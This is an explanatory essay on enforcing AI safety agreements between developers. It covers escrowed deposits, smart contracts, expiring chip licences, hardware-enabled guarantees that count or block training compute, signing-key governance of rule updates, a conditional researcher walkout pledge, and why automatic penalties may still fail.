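In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson compared certain business arrangements to an exchange of hostages. A party that hands over something it values makes its promise more believable, because it will lose the thing if it cheats. But the holder may be tempted to keep the hostage even if the promise is kept. Williamson therefore thought that a king who loves two daughters equally would do better to hand over the ugly one, because the holder would be less tempted to keep her.

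An AI agreement shouldn't pay forfeited deposits to the other developers, because a rival that stood to receive $1 billion would have a strong incentive to accuse an innocent company. The money could instead go to a fund for independent evaluations or to a public treasury.

Each developer could deposit cash or government bonds with an escrow agent, such as a bank, which would follow written instructions. If the agent receives a finding of breach signed by the arbitrators, it waits for a short appeal period and then pays the fund. If it receives no such finding, it returns the deposit when the agreement ends. The contractual penalties in Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement would serve a similar purpose, but the other parties might have to sue to collect them. With a deposit, a developer that objects has to go to court to stop the payment or get its money back.

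In the earlier example, only half of the breaches that an arbitrator found led to a penalty. If forfeiture always followed a finding, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty would double from 0.288 to 0.576, and the penalty needed to deter a breach would fall from about 3.5 to about 1.7 times the gain.

But a developer can also lose its deposit when the finding is wrong. Suppose an honest developer deposits $1 billion, undergoes four checks a year, and refills the deposit after each forfeiture. If a single alarm triggered forfeiture, the developer would lose an average of $200 million a year at the error rates above for breaches it hadn't committed. If forfeiture required two independent alarms, the average loss would fall to $10 million a year, which a frontier developer might accept as a cost of membership.

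Depositing the money in advance doesn't fully avoid the law on penalties either. In *Workers Trust v. Dojap* (1993), a seller of land in Jamaica kept a buyer's 25 per cent deposit after the buyer paid the balance late. The Privy Council, Jamaica's highest court of appeal, ordered the seller to return it because the customary deposit was 10 per cent and the seller couldn't justify a larger one.

A smart contract would replace the escrow agent with a computer program. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who developed the idea in a 1997 paper, considered the vending machine its ancestor because it completes a sale without a shopkeeper. He also imagined a car bought on credit whose lock would let the lender in if the borrower stopped paying, but he cautioned that the system shouldn't disable the car while someone was driving it at speed. Similarly, if a developer breaks a safety agreement, the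 program shouldn't abruptly shut down a model that hospitals are using.

Two developers could each send digital currency to a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The program would pay the fund if three of five named arbitrators signed a finding of breach. This removes the risk that a bank delays or refuses to pay, but the program can't monitor what happens inside a data centre, so the arbitrators still have to decide whether a breach took place. The gain seems small for a few large companies that can easily find a reputable bank.

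Programs can also contain mistakes, and the people who run the system can reverse a program's results if enough of them agree. In June 2016 an attacker took about $50 million worth of digital currency from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. A flaw in the code let the attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly before the program updated the balance. About five weeks later, most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of the ledger that returned the money, while a minority kept the old one.

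### Permissions that run out

A deposit is forfeited only if someone proves a breach, whereas a permission that expires requires the developer to prove its compliance each time it renews. For example, a cloud provider could require a new certificate from an evaluator each month before it lets a developer use more than a certain number of chips. A developer that withheld its records would then lose access, as would one whose records showed a breach.

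The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

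The mechanism prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but an automatic penalty can still fail if the parties dispute whether it was validly triggered or won't enforce it. When the United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, most of the Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. In 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

Chips can apply expiring permissions more strictly than governments can. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring licence works better than an order to stop, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order but cannot forge a renewal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips can check such licences without an internet connection.

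*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an AI chip's performance would fall to 1 per cent of normal when its licence expired. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic technique is familiar.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a version that would be harder to break. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each control a piece of logic the chip needs, so disabling a few would achieve little. To get a licence, the chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. Operators of isolated data centres might worry that secrets could leak out with those numbers.

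Shorter licences stop a cheat sooner but lapse by accident more often. A developer that breaks the agreement the day after renewing a three-month licence can keep using its chips for nearly three months. In the earlier model of a self-enforcing agreement, that is half the delay the parties could tolerate when the gain from a breach was large. If 1 per cent of renewals fail because of a lost file or a sick evaluator, a developer's chance of at least one accidental lapse in a year is 11 per cent with monthly licences and 41 per cent with weekly ones. A grace period of a few days would prevent most of these accidents and delay the consequence only slightly.

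### Chips that refuse forbidden work

An ordinary licence determines only whether a chip runs, but flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would also control what it runs. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the instructions and data passing in both directions. It can attest to what the chip has done and, if the parties want enforcement, block work that breaks the rules. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), included an interlock that would stop the main processor from loading any instructions that hadn't passed through the compliance processor.

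The enclosure protects both processors. If someone tries to open it, a circuit wipes the secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how the devices could enforce a limit on training compute:

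1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its own AI chip performs.
2. When the chip sends a result to another chip, it attaches a log of the operations behind that result.
3. The receiving processor adds the log to its own, with a separate entry for each chip.
4. If the total behind a result would exceed the limit, the processor blocks the work.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but a device that added this incoming total to chip A's own 2,000 would get 5,000.

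A developer could try to hide earlier training by stopping a run near the limit and feeding the partly trained model into a new run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor check large amounts of incoming data or having the device delay them. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10^27 operations.

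FlexHEGs could also let a developer bind itself. An owner could lock its chips to a set of rules for, say, six months, and would be unable to undo the lock early. A rival could verify the lock and make a matching one. Both could promise to renew two months before the locks ended, so that each would have warning if the other didn't. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that making the two locks take effect together is hard, and suggest that the parties take turns locking part of their chips. This self-binding version seems the most suitable for companies because it needs no permanent rule-maker.

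### Who can change the rules

The rules would have to change as AI changes and as people find mistakes in the first version. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which a small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, hold signing keys. A device accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Each version expires after a limited time, such as three months, and the device then locks unless its owner installs a new version. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

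Requiring unanimity gives every approver a veto, so the least worried approver decides how strict the rules can become. But if five developers hold the keys and only four must sign, any four can impose a change on the fifth, such as a rule that slows down a type of chip only the fifth uses. Any two can still block a change. An outside body with a veto could protect the minority. Competition law gives developers another reason not to hold all the keys themselves.

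The expiry date also gives power to whoever controls renewal. If renewing the rules also took four signatures out of five, two developers could withhold theirs and threaten to let everyone's chips lock. If one signature were enough, a developer could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a secure device that would number its signatures and would not sign two conflicting versions, but leave the details to later research.

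Such threats would be weaker if the chips fell back to a permanent baseline when the current rules expired. The baseline could allow small clusters and models already approved as safe. However, the approvers couldn't force owners to fix a mistake in the baseline, because it is designed to be outside the approvers' control.

### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of flexHEG agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips run whatever their owners want and provide proof of whether that work complied with the rules. The other parties decide how to respond to a breach, most likely by abandoning the limits too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, so no party can leave the agreement quickly, and the rules still apply to a stolen chip.

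Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than enforcement, although enforcement sounds stronger. Under an enforced ruleset, a party that unlocks its own chips gains a great advantage because its rivals' chips stay locked. Under verification, rivals can respond as soon as they notice a violation.

They support this with a simple model of two rivals. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each, and winning an uncontrolled race is worth V. The chance that the race ends in catastrophe is c, and the party that breaks the agreement first wins with probability w if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. A breach doesn't pay as long as

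V × (1 − c) × w < 1.

With V = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the agreement is stable if w is below 0.74. As an illustration, w might be 0.6 under verification and 0.8 for a party that has secretly unlocked its chips under a ruleset. The expected value of a breach would then be 0.81 under verification and 1.08 for the party with unlocked chips, so only that party would cheat.

The comparison doesn't include how hard it is to unlock the chips. Under verification every party can cheat on any day it likes, whereas under a ruleset most parties never can. The model's assumption that losing is worth nothing also fits states better than companies, since a company that comes second may still make a great deal of money. If losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.5, the condition becomes

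(1 − c) × [V × w + 0.5 × (1 − w)] < 1,

and w must be below 0.61. Companies would therefore need faster detection than the original model implies.

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which a ruleset would be better. If a few hours of forbidden work could give someone a decisive advantage, there would be no time to respond to a breach, so the chips would have to prevent it. Writing in April 2025, they didn't think this was especially plausible.

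The choice is some way off in any case. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap from the same month set out a research effort, costing between $10 million and $100 million, to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, a way to record the chips' work accurately, and software to check that record against the rules. They thought devices added to existing machines could be in use within two to four years if integration went smoothly. New chips with the technology built in might take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones from frontier work.

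Some simpler components existed. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing software to record how a model was trained. But in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said that hardware enforcement "remains largely theoretical". The roadmap also prioritized enclosures that show tampering over ones that disable the chip. Showing tampering is enough for verification but not for binding promises about the future, so the first devices would probably support only verification.

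### A conditional pledge by researchers

A consequence can also take effect when enough people sign a pledge, rather than when someone breaches an agreement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a pledge for individual employees of the leading laboratories. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every listed laboratory signed too. They could take leave, strike, or come to work but accept only safety projects. The provisional list is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

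A website would verify each signatory's employer and publish a running total for each laboratory without naming it. The signatories' names would stay sealed until all seven laboratories reached the threshold. This would protect the first people to sign, who would otherwise risk their jobs before knowing whether anyone would join them.

Only the publication of the names would be automatic. Each researcher would still have to choose to stop work, and some would surely reconsider once their employer had seen the list. Those who stopped could lose their income or job, and workers on US H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job. Even so, breaking a public promise to colleagues would be embarrassing, so the pledge would probably have some effect.

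The threshold is also hard to reach because the least willing laboratory determines the outcome. If each of the seven had an independent 70 per cent chance of reaching N signatures, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 8 per cent. Requiring only five of the seven would raise it to 65 per cent but allow up to two laboratories to continue development. One reader of the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part.

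The proposal has no safe way to check who has signed. Verifying a work email address could alert the employer, while a weaker check would let outsiders sign and trigger the walkout falsely. The proposal would begin with a survey to find out whether researchers would accept any version of the pledge. Even a pledge that never took effect would measure their concern better than another open letter, because signers would be accepting a real risk.

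### Whether automation prevents leniency

The main attraction of an automatic consequence is that nobody can let a powerful party off at the last moment. The history of the euro shows why parties to an agreement might want this and why it may not be enough. European Union rules limit government deficits to 3 per cent of national income. In 2003 France and Germany both exceeded the limit, and the other countries' finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. A 2011 reform made leniency harder by having a fine recommended by the European Commission take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it within ten days.

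In 2016, after the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits, the Commission recommended fines of zero. The same year, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it had been lenient towards France "because it is France". The reform had made it harder for governments to block a fine, but the Commission could still decide not to propose one.

An auditor or arbitrator would face the same temptation. If reporting a failed test automatically costs six companies billions of dollars, the person responsible for the report will look hard for a reason not to sign it. In the deposit example, certain forfeiture doubled the chance of a penalty, but only because arbitrators still found a breach in 80 per cent of the cases with good evidence. If the severe penalty made them reluctant and that figure fell to 50 per cent, the overall chance would be 0.36.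 That is still higher than the 0.288 without certain forfeiture, but the advantage would disappear at 40 per cent. Moderate automatic penalties may therefore deter more than severe ones.

A second limitation is that a program needs an exact rule, so it cannot enforce a promise as vague as the White House Accord's "robust" controls. Even detailed knowledge of a computation may not reveal its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in software, where the chip cannot detect whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Rules are much easier to code when they depend on a total number of operations, a missed deadline or a missing certificate.

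Trying to write the code can still expose gaps in an agreement before the parties sign it. In the dispute over the run of 1.04 × 10^27 operations, nobody had decided whether repeated work counted, and a programmer would have had to ask. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the choice of what the first rules should enforce the most consequential design decision, and recommends starting with only three minimal rules. But a fixed rule gives the wrong result in cases nobody foresaw, so the parties still need a quick way to appeal to arbitrators, at least when the consequence is hard to reverse.

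Shared automatic systems can also spread one mistake to every party. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled flights and hospitals cancelled appointments. A mistaken rule that locked every frontier developer's chips on the same day could do similar damage. The developers could install each update on 1 per cent of their chips first, but most chips would then run under the old rules for a while. A developer that delayed updating the rest could keep doing work that the new rules already blocked on its rivals' chips.

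The parties to an agreement may not control updates to existing chips. Many chips accept only firmware (built-in software) signed by the manufacturer, so Petrie and Aarne expect that changing it would require substantial help from chip designers. If NVIDIA signed the updates for most developers and Google signed them for its own chips, Google could loosen its own limits at will, while its rivals would have to ask NVIDIA. Developers could treat the rules as equally binding on all of them only if the guarantee processor had a separate set of keys that no manufacturer could replace on its own.
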